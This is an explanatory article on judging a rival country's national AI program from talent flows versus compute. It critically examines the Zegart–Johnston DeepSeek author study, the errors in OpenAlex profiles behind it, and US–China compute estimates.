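# AI talent flows and hiring patterns as indicators of national AI program strength

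## Judging a rival's AI program by its people

Talent data are evidence about where artificial intelligence (AI) researchers train, move and work. Governments and think tanks use them, with other evidence, to estimate the strength of another country's national AI program. Here, a national AI program means the companies, universities, state laboratories and military bodies that develop advanced AI in a country, whether or not one authority directs them. The data come from the author lists of research conferences, career histories, job advertisements and the recruitment notices of military institutes. Most of the published work concerns China and the United States. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) reports that the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment names China "the most capable competitor" in AI.

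### Why estimate from outside

A state can measure part of a rival's AI program directly by testing the models its companies release. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the newest model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and CAISI (2026) placed it about eight months behind the best American models. On tests DeepSeek chose, the model matched American models about two months old, while in its technical paper the company concedes a lag of three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI's figure deserves more weight because the center fixed its list of tests in advance and included some that are not public. Even so, the estimates for this one public model ranged from two to eight months.

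Outsiders cannot test models that a rival keeps private. In The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec says that China operates models that are not publicly available, so the true gap may be smaller than the public one. A rival's released models therefore show only the minimum it can do. A treaty would not remove this problem. Under the one proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), each party would still make its own estimates of the others' work, and projects inside military facilities might remain inaccessible.

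Estimates of this kind have been badly wrong in both directions. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes an underestimate. In October 1946, American analysts expected a Soviet atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they thought mid-1953 was the most probable date, and they repeated that estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested a bomb.

The analysts had evidence about both the people and the materials in the Soviet program. British intelligence reported in June 1945 that Nikolaus Riehl, whose firm had made uranium metal for Nazi Germany, had left the country with six coworkers. The next year a German physicist, back from a job interview with Riehl in the Soviet Union, described uranium work on a production scale at a plant near Moscow. From December 1946 an engineer at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in eastern Germany, reported on its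 output of very pure calcium, a metal used to extract uranium from ore. Shipments soon reached 30 tons a month, enough to make perhaps 60 tons of uranium metal. The whole United States made only 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. But the analysts based their conclusion on prewar geological surveys, which showed little good uranium ore on Soviet territory, although the Soviets were by then mining usable deposits in the Urals.

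The CIA's director argued afterwards that an error of "a few months" was no surprise, according to the National Security Archive. That figure is roughly right if measured from mid-1950, the earliest date his analysts had thought possible, but the error was nearly four years if measured from the date they thought most probable.

Within a decade, American intelligence made the opposite error and overestimated the Soviet Union. In December 1957, two months after the Soviets launched Sputnik, an American estimate considered as many as 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles possible by mid-1961. Another official estimate, in the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate*, gave a range of 140 to 200 for the same date. The actual number in 1961 was four, according to Raymond Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. The supposed Soviet lead, known as the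 "missile gap", became an issue in the 1960 presidential election, although the United States never had fewer such missiles in place than the Soviet Union, as the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* notes.

Garthoff explains that the estimators tended to estimate too high because they believed an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would only lead to more protection than necessary. He thinks they overlooked that Soviet plans were partly a reaction to American ones, so an inflated estimate, and the weapons it justified, could enlarge the threat. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev also encouraged the mistake. He boasted of factories turning out missiles "like sausages", and told his son that what counted was that Americans believed in Soviet power.

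Anyone who estimates the strength of an AI program can make either error. A government that underestimates a rival's program may keep relying on export controls that no longer constrain the rival, as the analysts in 1948 relied on restrictions on laboratory equipment. A government that overestimates it may speed up its own program and give the rival a reason to do the same.

### What program strength means

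Program strength is a country's ability to build and use frontier models, now or within a stated time. Frontier models are those at or near the highest general capability reached anywhere. The time limit matters because many countries could eventually build today's frontier model. Commentators often confuse program strength with research output, the number of graduates or commercial adoption.

Research output is the easiest indicator to mistake for strength. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, the Global AI Talent Tracker found that 41 percent of authors at the machine learning conference NeurIPS worked in China in 2025 and 34 percent in the United States. Peking University ranked first among institutions, a position Google held in 2022. China leads by that measure, but its best model trailed by eight months in CAISI's tests a few months later.

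Graduates may work outside the country that trained them. *America's Got AI Talent* (2020), by the think tank MacroPolo, reports that nearly a third of the researchers counted in the first edition of the tracker had taken their first degree in China. Only 34 percent of that group were still there, and about 56 percent were in the United States. Judging the two programs by their graduates would therefore have credited China with researchers who were working in the United States.

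Adoption depends on price and convenience as well as capability. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are widely used across the American economy, and attributed this to cost, ease of customization and near-frontier performance. The committee also argues that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, a Chinese model's popularity is weaker evidence than it seems that Chinese developers could build the next one unaided. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes these developers as also pursuing kinds of progress other than frontier capability, partly because of constraints on the industry and partly because of Beijing's policy.

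### The inputs, and five kinds of talent data

Building a frontier model takes people, compute (the computing capacity used to train and run it), training data and money. *The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, gives much the same list but adds algorithms, though these are largely the work of the people already listed.

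Talent data cover authorship, career histories, migration, job postings and recruitment notices, while compute data cover chip purchases and production, data centers, electricity use and training runs. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, which is within the output range of a large naval reactor.

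Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, who wrote the Carnegie edition of the tracker, call talent "a quantifiable input" and the contest over models "essentially a proxy competition for talent". Researchers can be counted, but the count is a doubtful measure of the whole contest, because two equally good teams with unequal supplies of chips are unlikely to build equally good models.

Five kinds of talent data do most of the work:

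- Conference authorship: the names and employers on papers that a leading conference has accepted. NeurIPS alone accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors in 2025.
- Migration: where a researcher studied, set against where the same person works later. The University of Virginia's *Artificial Intelligence Knowledge Supply Chain* uses such records to estimate that the United States trained about 30 percent of top AI researchers until 2016 and under 20 percent since 2020.
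- Return programs: the schemes through which a state offers its researchers abroad a post, money or a laboratory at home, and the record of who accepts.
- Job postings: the skills an employer wants, where, and for how many people.
- Defense-linked recruitment: hiring by military bodies, by defense companies, and by universities with formal ties to the armed forces or the defense industry.

A job posting appears before anyone is hired, a migration record after someone has moved, and a conference paper after the research is finished. Employers also write their own postings, so they can use them to hide a project or to exaggerate one, as Khrushchev exaggerated Soviet missile strength.

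### Stock, flow and lead time

A country's stock of researchers is how many work there on a given date, and its flows are how many arrive or leave over a given period. Suppose Country A has 5,000 top researchers and loses a net 300 a year, while Country B has 2,000 and gains a net 400. A has 3,000 more researchers, but the gap shrinks by 700 a year, so B would catch up in a little over four years if those rates held. An analyst who saw only the stocks would miss that B was catching up, and one who saw only the flows might think B was already ahead.

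Published figures sometimes blur the distinction between stocks and flows. Under the heading of talent flows, Carnegie gives a ratio of 30 to 1 between the United States and China in 2025, down from 46 to 1 in 2022. This means that for every researcher with an American first degree who works in China, 30 researchers with a Chinese first degree work in the United States. Both sides of the ratio are stocks, so the people counted may have moved last year or twenty years ago. The drop suggests that something changed, but not what. If the number of Chinese-origin researchers in the United States had stayed the same, a rise of about half in the much smaller group of Americans in China would explain the whole drop.

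A leading indicator changes before the thing it points to, and a lagging indicator changes afterwards. Suppose a laboratory in Country B advertises for fifty engineers who can run very large clusters of chips, finishes a frontier model a year later, and presents papers about it eleven months after that. The advertisements are a leading indicator of the model, and the papers are a lagging one. Tests like CAISI's are also lagging indicators, because nobody can test a model before it exists.

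Lead time is the interval between when outsiders could first see a sign and when the capability appeared. If the laboratory advertised the jobs publicly, the lead time was twelve months. If it recruited by private message and the new engineers did not update their public profiles until October, the lead time was three months, even though the hiring happened just as early.

The Soviet bomb gives real intervals to compare with the invented ones. The British report on Riehl came four years and two months before the test, and the first report of the calcium came two years and eight months before it. The evidence about people came a year and a half earlier but was vaguer. Steury notes that the reports on German scientists gave some idea of the scale of the Soviet effort but nothing direct about its progress, whereas the calcium allowed a calculation in tons. Both intervals depend partly on hindsight,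 because they start from signs that turned out to matter and leave out the recruits and shipments that led nowhere.

### Three questions, one figure

The share of NeurIPS authors working in China rose from 27 percent in 2022 to 41 percent in 2025. A reader could cite that rise as proof that China's program is now the strongest, that it will become the strongest, or that Beijing has started a new national effort. The rise is much better evidence for some of these claims than for others.

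Data about a program's people adds little to what tests of released models show about its current strength. For example, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, was significantly below the most recent frontier models on cyber tasks. A developer may have stronger models it hasn't released, but counting conference authors would not show whether it does.

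The figure is better used to estimate how strong the program could become, because a growing supply of researchers widens what a state can attempt. The danger is treating what a state could do as what it will do, which is how the missile gap arose. According to the Arms Control Association, the intelligence agencies projected how many missiles the Soviets *could* deploy, and the public debate compared that number with what the United States planned to deploy. Defense Secretary Thomas Gates did not give Congress an estimate of what the Soviets probably *would* do until January 1960. Likewise, a state with a large pool of researchers could attempt more, but it may not have the chips, or be willing to spend the money, to make use of them.

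A new state program would appear as a break in a pattern, which a national total can hide completely. A country with 500 suitable researchers that moves 80 of them to one closed site in a single season still has 500. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) therefore looks to narrower evidence of a covert project, including hiring or chip rentals that show up in financial intelligence, and interviews with researchers and people close to them. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect a loss of control over an AI system, lists unusual shifts in a laboratory's public hiring among its indicators. It also warns that some of the most telling indicators, such as odd allocations of computing capacity, are not visible from open sources.

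A small project would be the hardest to detect. In work for *Plan A*, its proposal for a US–China agreement to slow AI development, the forecasting group AI Futures Project estimated that China could divert 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without the United States getting unambiguous evidence, if it began a year before the deal. The group's members had different intuitions about covert projects, and it remains substantially uncertain. If the range is even roughly right, a secret program could have too few chips to noticeably change a national chip count, and too few staff to noticeably change a count of 25,000 authors.

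Analysts disagree about how to weigh evidence about talent against evidence about compute. Some argue that talent gives the earlier warning, because a program has to gather people before it can train anything. Others argue that compute is the better measure, because they can count chips and megawatts and because giant data centers are, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* puts it, "hard to hide". A third group considers each weak evidence alone, since researchers without chips cannot build a frontier model, and analysts cannot tell from a large building with a heavy power supply who works inside or on what.

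## The case that talent gives the earliest warning

The argument for watching talent rests on three premises: few people can build a frontier model, those people must train for years and come together in one place before they build anything, and their studies, papers and employers are on public record. If all three are true, an outsider who follows careers should see a strong program forming before it releases a product and before its chip purchases reveal its purpose.

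The best-known advocates are Amy Zegart, a senior fellow at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, and Emerson Johnston, who was a master's student at Stanford when they began. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, traced the careers of the people behind DeepSeek's models and called the company an "early-warning indicator", by which they meant a sign that America's advantage in talent is eroding. This is a weaker claim than the full argument, because they did not show that data about talent had warned anyone of DeepSeek.

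Zegart does want the data for that purpose, though. In a podcast interview for the Hoover Institution (2025), she said she would like a map of AI researchers like the Pentagon's maps of how many missiles or tanks each country has. She thinks hardware is a poor guide to a technology that depends largely on what people know. She said DeepSeek had matched OpenAI's best model with less money and less compute, so judging it by its spending would have underrated it. Her own paper weakens the point about money, because it cites experts who put the true computing cost of DeepSeek's V3 model near half a billion dollars, against the $6 million reported in headlines.

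### How well the premises hold

Eight people told Reuters that there are between a few dozen and about a thousand elite AI researchers. Recruiters have reasons to call talent scarce, but companies pay as if it is. Top researchers at OpenAI regularly received more than $10 million a year, while top engineers at large technology companies averaged about $540,000. Fortune (2026) describes the people with the experience to train frontier models as "a relatively small group".

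If the number is near a thousand, it is less than 4 percent of NeurIPS authors in 2025, so a count of all those authors would reveal little about where the thousand work. Scarcity is therefore a reason to track named individuals, as Zegart and Johnston did, rather than trust national totals. Even a list of names would miss people from other fields until they moved into AI, if it started from AI specialists. Zeki Data, a firm that tracks AI talent, told Reuters that Anthropic had been hiring theoretical physicists and that other companies had hired from quantum computing.

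AI researchers are trained before they build systems. In Odd Lots' *Inside the China-US Competition for AI Experts*, a podcast interview from about the spring of 2024, Damien Ma of the Global AI Talent Tracker said that where researchers attend graduate school is a key indicator of where they later work. He also linked China's growing supply of top researchers to its education ministry's 2018 decision to make AI a separate undergraduate major. Universities then launched more than 2,300 programs. The first students finished around 2022, so anyone reading the ministry's announcements had four years' notice of the graduates.

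Hiring people can take much less time than training them. Mira Murati left her post as OpenAI's chief technology officer in September 2024 and recruited 20 of its employees before she announced her own company the following February. The company soon had about 60 people but had not yet released a product. An outsider who followed those 60 careers would have known that a serious laboratory was forming, but not what it would build or how well.

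Careers are most visible when people publish or keep public profiles. Using Zeki's records, Fortune reported that Google DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Companies sometimes announce their hiring plans. Liu (2026) reports in *China’s DeepSeek to at Least Double Workforce in Race to AGI* that DeepSeek said in June 2026 that it would at least double every department.

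Zegart cites a meeting with Stanford's AI faculty as evidence that open sources were enough. The meeting took place a few weeks after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and none of the professors had been surprised. They had followed the company for a couple of years, while the CIA, she said, was taken by surprise. She did not say what information the professors had used. DeepSeek published models and technical papers throughout 2024, so they may have been reading its research rather than its employees' résumés.

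Ma's own record is harder to reconcile with the argument. Few people knew the talent data better, and he thought others had paid it too little attention. Yet in the same interview he said that China would probably concentrate on industrial uses such as manufacturing, robotics and biotechnology, and that chatbots fitted less comfortably with its system of government. DeepSeek released R1 less than a year later. Ma knew from the tracker that China was producing nearly half of the world's top AI researchers, but he could not have learned from it what some of them were about to build.

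### The people behind DeepSeek

Zegart and Johnston collected 223 names from the author lists of the five papers that DeepSeek had published since its founding in 2023. They looked the names up in OpenAlex, a free catalog of scholarly work that gives each author a profile with publications, citations and past institutions. They found usable profiles for 211 people and institutions for 201 of them. They then used scripts to sort each person's institutions by date, and counted a move from China to the United States and back as a return.

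Of the 201 researchers, 197 had a Chinese affiliation at some point and 111 had only Chinese affiliations. The authors conclude that China can now train world-class AI researchers without sending them abroad. Only 49, about a quarter, had ever had an American affiliation: 31 for a single year, nine for two to four years, and nine for five or more.

Zegart and Johnston gave more weight to the order of moves than to the length of stay. Nineteen of the 49 had started in China, gone abroad and returned, and another 11 had started in the United States and ended up in China. Only seven had gone from China to the United States and stayed. Zegart and Johnston interpret this as a one-way transfer of knowledge, with American universities as steppingstones.

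Zegart and Johnston also identified a "Key Team" of 31 people who had worked on all five DeepSeek papers. OpenAlex listed affiliations for 28 of them, and half of those had spent part of their careers outside China. The two used citation counts to argue that DeepSeek's staff, whom the press had described as young and untested, were "not so green after all". The Key Team had a median of 501 citations, compared with 338 for the 265 authors OpenAI listed for its o1 model.

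That comparison sets DeepSeek's core group against OpenAI's full list. When the full lists are compared, DeepSeek's median is 249 citations, about a quarter lower than OpenAI's. DeepSeek's median h-index is slightly higher, at 7 against 6. A person's h-index is the largest number h such that they have h papers with at least h citations each. OpenAI's average is far higher, at 4,403 citations against 1,059, because a few of its researchers are very famous. These figures support the paper's narrower claim that DeepSeek depended less on stars, but not Zegart's statement in the interview that DeepSeek's "average bench was better".

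### The 2026 update

In June 2026 Johnston and Zegart extended the study to seven papers, adding those for DeepSeek's V3.2 and V4 models. According to the Hoover Institution, the earlier findings held and most had "sharpened". The table compares the two editions, with percentages calculated from their counts where Johnston and Zegart give none.

| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
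| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 (90%) | 271 (76%) |
| Only Chinese affiliations | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| Ever had a US affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Median citations, all authors | 249 | 681 |
| Key Team members with only Chinese affiliations | 14 of 28 | 10 of 31 |

Small changes in two of these rows count against the thesis of a purely domestic pipeline. The share with only Chinese affiliations fell slightly, and the share with American experience rose from about 24 to 30 percent. In the update, 70.3 percent of the internationally mobile researchers ended up in China. The closest comparable figure for 2025 is 67 percent (60 of the 90 people who had any affiliation outside China), so this too changed little.

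The row for known affiliations matters most to the claim that careers are visible. In 2025 Zegart and Johnston could not find affiliations for about one in ten DeepSeek authors, and a year later the share was nearly one in four. The ten people in the first study who had profiles but no known affiliations averaged 4.4 publications, and Zegart and Johnston took them to be junior. If the newcomers resemble them, a company that grows by hiring young people becomes harder to track as it expands.

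Median citations nearly tripled, but that is weak evidence that DeepSeek's staff became more accomplished. In its summary, the Hoover Institution says the update used a "stricter inclusion criterion" but does not define it. Excluding people with thin records raises the median even if nobody's work has changed. The ten people without institutions, for example, averaged 8.6 citations.

DeepSeek's success also raised its researchers' citation counts. Everyone named on the R1 paper, including data annotators, gets credit for each citation of it, and Johnston and Zegart accept that the rise partly reflects how quickly the field took up the company's 2025 work. Because counts gathered after a breakthrough are partly a result of it, they don't show what an analyst would have seen beforehand.

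The Key Team's figures more likely changed because the OpenAlex records changed than because people moved. Anyone who worked on all seven papers also worked on the first five, so a Key Team that still has 31 members should be the same 31 people, unless the new rule changed who counts. Yet the number with only Chinese affiliations fell from 14 to 10. For that drop to reflect real moves, at least four people would have had to acquire a foreign affiliation in little more than a year while still writing DeepSeek's papers. The summary also gives the team's earlier median as roughly 700 citations, but the 2025 paper gives 501.

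### Studying a company that had already succeeded

Zegart and Johnston chose to study DeepSeek because it had surprised the world. They collected their data in February 2025 and published in April, three months after DeepSeek released R1. A study that chooses a team after it has succeeded can describe that team, but it cannot show that anyone could have used the description to identify the team in advance.

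The study compares DeepSeek only with OpenAI. It has no figures for other Chinese laboratories, so it cannot show how often a core team like DeepSeek's succeeds. If twenty Chinese laboratories had such teams and two of them built a frontier model, an analyst who issued a warning about every team would have been wrong nine times out of ten. The headline finding, that DeepSeek's staff were largely educated in China, is the least useful for telling strong laboratories from weak ones, because the same is probably true of almost any company in Hangzhou.

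An analyst could have done much of the work earlier, since three of the five papers were out by June 2024, seven months before R1. But DeepSeek published those author lists in the papers that introduced its models, so anyone who had the names also had evidence of what the company could build. To get an earlier warning from talent data, the analyst would have needed a list of employees from another source, such as professional profiles or university contacts.

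Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (2025), the short version for policymakers, concludes that export controls and investment in computing cannot fully answer the challenge. That may be right, but it is a conclusion about what makes a program strong, and it could be true even if career records gave no useful warning.

### Several people in one record

The study's accuracy depends on whether each OpenAlex profile describes one person. Chinese names make this difficult, because international journals print them in the Latin alphabet, where names written with different characters can become identical. According to OpenAlex's *Disambiguation*, the catalog's software distinguishes authors by comparing their names, coauthors, institutions, topics and citation patterns, along with their ORCID, an identity number that researchers can register. OpenAlex acknowledges that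 the software can split one person's work across several profiles or merge several people's work into one.

The merged profiles can be enormous. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields (2026)* points to an OpenAlex author profile under the name Xiaohong Chen that lists 19,030 publications.

*Research on the Applicability of Author Identifiers in Scientific Paper Databases* (Shi, Deng and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct test, checking five databases against verified publication lists for 825 Chinese scientists. OpenAlex was the least accurate. Its precision, the share of papers in a profile that belonged to the scientist, was 39.7 percent, compared with 83.1 percent for Scopus, the best database. OpenAlex overstated the scientists' output by nearly 200 percent.

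Shi and colleagues then used each database to repeat an earlier study that had found that young scientists who returned to China published more than similar ones who stayed abroad. The effect was no longer statistically significant with OpenAlex data and appeared about twice its true size with Scopus data.

Judging the DeepSeek study by the 39.7 percent figure may be too harsh. The team picked out likely profiles by hand for the other databases but searched OpenAlex by full name, which brought in far more false candidates. But Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, tested 900 scholars each from China, the United States and Europe, and also found that OpenAlex's precision was "not high" in any of the three. One profile, under the name Zhiguo Zhang, had three unrelated sets of institutions. In information and electronics,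 the field closest to DeepSeek's, OpenAlex did find more than 90 percent of the papers it should have, though a profile that includes all of a person's papers can also include someone else's.

The 2025 paper shows many signs of this problem. Peiyi Wang and Bingxuan Wang belong to the Key Team, so they worked on every DeepSeek paper up to January 2025, but Zegart and Johnston list both among the seven people who moved from China to the United States and stayed. They also name four DeepSeek authors who appear never to have studied or worked in China, including one at Intel's British branch. OpenAlex probably confused these people with others, although all of them could have worked from abroad for DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou.

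The list of American institutions is even odder, and includes Boston Children's Hospital, the drug companies Pfizer and Amgen, a cancer center in Texas and a maker of fuel cells. Within the Key Team, Dejian Yang is listed as having been at Pharmaron, which does contract research for drug companies, and Jiashi Li at Hoshi University, a pharmacy school in Tokyo. Zhenda Xie is listed with eight years at the University of California, Los Angeles, and with Optica, a society for optics researchers, which suggests that the record includes a physicist with the same name.

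DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is listed as one of six people who moved back and forth between China and the United States. Liang studied at Zhejiang University and made his career in Hangzhou, so his profile, too, probably includes somebody else. Two other entries on the list, Creative Commons and ORCID itself, may instead be there because OpenAlex's software, which extracts institutions from the text of papers, misidentified a copyright license or an identity number as an employer.

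Zegart treated the medical affiliations as real. She said in the interview that some of the researchers had been in medical and bioengineering programs, and her host connected this with Liang's stated wish to bring together people from different fields. Some of them may have been in such programs. Zegart also said she had expected the American affiliations to cluster in the computer science departments at Stanford, Berkeley and MIT, but the 49 people were spread over 65 institutions in 26 states, with no more than three at any one institution. Such a wide spread would be unlikely for researchers chosen for their AI skills but could easily arise if the records included other people with the same names. A single paper by a namesake in Ohio would also look exactly like a one-year stay, the most common kind in the study.

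Merging would also distort the citation figures, because someone else's papers add citations, institutions and countries to a profile all at once. That could help explain why the DeepSeek authors with American affiliations looked the most accomplished, with a median of 565 citations against 249 for the whole group. It could also explain why the average DeepSeek author had 61 publications, even though many of those listed worked in data annotation, business or compliance. If merging inflated DeepSeek's numbers more than OpenAI's, the press may have been right that DeepSeek's staff were inexperienced.

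Other errors instead make researchers look less mobile than they are. *The many faces of mobility* (2018), which used a different sorting method, warns that splitting East Asian researchers' records has this effect. Zhao and Chen found that 87 of their 900 Chinese scholars had more than one OpenAlex profile. A person who took a degree abroad without publishing there might also leave no trace of it in OpenAlex, so "only Chinese affiliations" does not prove that someone never left China, as Zegart and Johnston put it.

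The harm from merging different people's records depends on whom a study covers. *Beyond coauthorship (2026)*, a study of transportation research that also used OpenAlex, found that shared East Asian surnames were its main remaining source of error. A spot check of its 30 most central researchers still found no misattributed papers. But the team had first cleaned the data further by combining duplicate profiles and settling some cases by hand, and prominent researchers are easier to check than the junior staff who make up much of DeepSeek's list.

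Most of DeepSeek's people therefore probably did build their careers at Chinese institutions, but OpenAlex adds less support for this than it seems to, because a profile belonging to a different researcher in China would still count as Chinese. The evidence that some trained in the United States and then returned to China is much less certain, because it rests on the 49 records where confusion with a namesake abroad could distort the result most.

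Neither the 2025 paper nor the Hoover Institution's summary of the update discusses such errors. For small groups, Shi and colleagues recommend collecting each scientist's full career history to decide which papers are theirs. The Key Team has only 31 members, few enough to check one by one against university pages, theses and professional profiles.

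## The case that compute is the better measure

DeepSeek's researchers were hard to count because OpenAlex mixes up people who share a name, and harder to compare because no standard unit measures a researcher's ability. Chips avoid both problems because those of the same model are interchangeable and the maker publishes how fast they run. Analysts who favor compute data argue that they can therefore measure a rival's computing capacity more reliably than its staff, and that this capacity limits which models the rival can train.

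*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) names four properties that make compute unusual among the inputs to AI: it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated. The paper is about regulating AI, not assessing a rival, but it argues that among the powers compute gives governments is the ability to track and assess the development and use of advanced AI, which intelligence analysts also want.

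### Four properties, and whether talent shares them

Compute is detectable because training a large model often takes thousands of specialized chips in one data center, which draws a great deal of power for as long as the chips run. Researchers don't need such a facility, and although they are easy to find while they publish, they can keep working after they stop publishing.

Compute is excludable because chips are physical objects that suppliers can keep from a particular user. Sastry and colleagues consider it much harder to restrict access to data, algorithms or trained models. Talent is only partly excludable. The United States can refuse a Chinese researcher a visa, but it cannot stop Chinese universities from training more researchers or take back what a returnee has learned. Excludability matters most to a government that wants to slow a rival down. It helps an analyst mainly because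 export licensing creates records of who bought what.

Talent's biggest disadvantage against compute is that it is harder to quantify. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the inputs to AI, converts different chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. The conversion matters because chips keep getting faster. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips Google designs, rose by about 65 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, but the total computing power shipped doubled. Nobody can convert researchers into a common unit like this. Citations are the usual substitute, but a few famous authors can dominate a team's average.

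A few companies dominate AI chip design, fabrication and the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip and that Nvidia accounts for over 60 percent of the world's AI compute. An analyst can therefore learn a lot from a few companies' accounts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* lists earnings reports, company disclosures and analyst coverage among its sources. Researchers, by contrast, come from a far larger number of universities. People who have trained frontier models are concentrated in a few companies, but those companies don't have to report their staff the way Nvidia reports its sales.

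In China this last advantage is shrinking. According to Epoch AI, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power there, at least by the chips' rated speed. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, one speaker says that TSMC made many of Huawei's 910B chips, which then reached China illegally, but that outsiders don't know how many the Chinese manufacturer SMIC made.

### From a chip count to a training run

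To estimate the compute used in a training run, an analyst multiplies four numbers:

training compute = chips × operations per second × utilization × time

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that training OpenAI's GPT-4, a frontier model in 2023, required approximately 25,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most developers use for AI. The other figures in this example are assumptions: Nvidia A100 chips with a rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second, a run of 95 days, and 35 percent utilization, which is the share of its rated speed that a chip actually delivers during the run.

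1. At their rated speed, 25,000 chips would perform 25,000 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ = 7.8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second.
2. At 35 percent utilization they perform about 2.7 × 10¹⁸.
3. A run of 95 days lasts about 8.2 million seconds.
4. The total is therefore about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

Every factor can be wrong. A chip's rated speed depends on how precisely it stores each number and, as Epoch AI warns about Huawei, may differ from real performance. Utilization is harder to see from outside because it depends on software and on the engineers who run the cluster. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, note that Huawei still has to mature the software that determines how much of its hardware developers actually use. Time is uncertain because power consumption may show that a data center is busy, but not whether the operator is training a new model or serving customers with an old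 one.

If the analyst knows only that the run used 20,000 to 30,000 chips at 25 to 45 percent utilization for 60 to 120 days, the total could be anywhere from 0.8 × 10²⁵ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations. That range of more than five to one is equivalent to about a year of growth, since the compute used to train frontier language models has been growing fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The analyst could therefore tell roughly which generation a model belongs to, but not whether a rival is level with the leader or eight months behind.

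When the analyst starts from a national total, the number of chips in the run is the most uncertain factor in the calculation. Estimates in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If one developer ran 1 percent of them for 90 days at 35 percent utilization, it would perform about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, more than twice the GPT-4 figure. If the state pooled half of them for a run of the same length and utilization, it would perform 50 times as many operations.

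AI developers hold very different shares of the world's compute. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, written before 2026, puts Google at about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI at 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek at barely 1 percent. Epoch AI likewise finds that the top frontier labs don't use much of the world's AI compute. The AI Futures Project argues that what counts is the compute in a single project. In its scenario, China has only 15 percent of the world's compute but puts 10 percent of the world's compute into one national effort, which would at least match OpenAI's share. A national chip count is therefore good evidence of the largest training run a country could attempt, but much weaker evidence of the largest it has made.

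### The American and Chinese shares

Recent estimates, including two sets of shares from Epoch AI, all give the United States several times as much AI compute as China. Avi Parrack of the research group Forethought puts the ratio at 9 to 1 in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), and the writer Dan Wang puts it at roughly 7 to 1 in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

| Estimate | What it covers | United States | China | Ratio |
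|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2025 | Performance of GPU clusters | about 75% | 15% | 5 to 1 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | AI compute acquired since 2022, including chips made in China | 72% | about 10% | 7 to 1 |
| Parrack, October 2026 | AI compute | – | – | 9 to 1 |
| Freedom Frequency, November 2026 | Compute capacity | – | – | 7 to 1 |

In the first two rows, China's earlier share of 15 percent comes from a list of known clusters and its later share of 10 percent comes from customs records and domestic production, so the difference does not show a decline. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch's cluster data, advises reading the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. The largest known gaps are smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, and the computing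 that Chinese companies rent abroad, which that estimate excludes.

Estimates of China's own chip production agree more closely. Somala and Bye multiply the performance of each chip by the number produced and find that Huawei will make roughly 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations reached about the same figure, even after assuming that Huawei would make two million chips that year. For 2025, it had assumed twice the highest public estimate. Even a large error in the count of Huawei's chips would therefore leave Huawei far behind Nvidia. The gap also appears between individual data centers. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier (2026) estimates that the Horinger site in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data center.

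Advocates of compute as the better measure point out that China has more NeurIPS authors than the United States, but its best models are still behind. An analyst who looked only at talent would have expected China to lead. In *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*, Adamson, Khan and colleagues add that China produces more graduates with science and engineering doctorates, generates several times as much electricity, and has the same access to public internet data. They call chips America's main advantage. If China is level or ahead on everything else, a shortage of chips is the obvious explanation for the lag.

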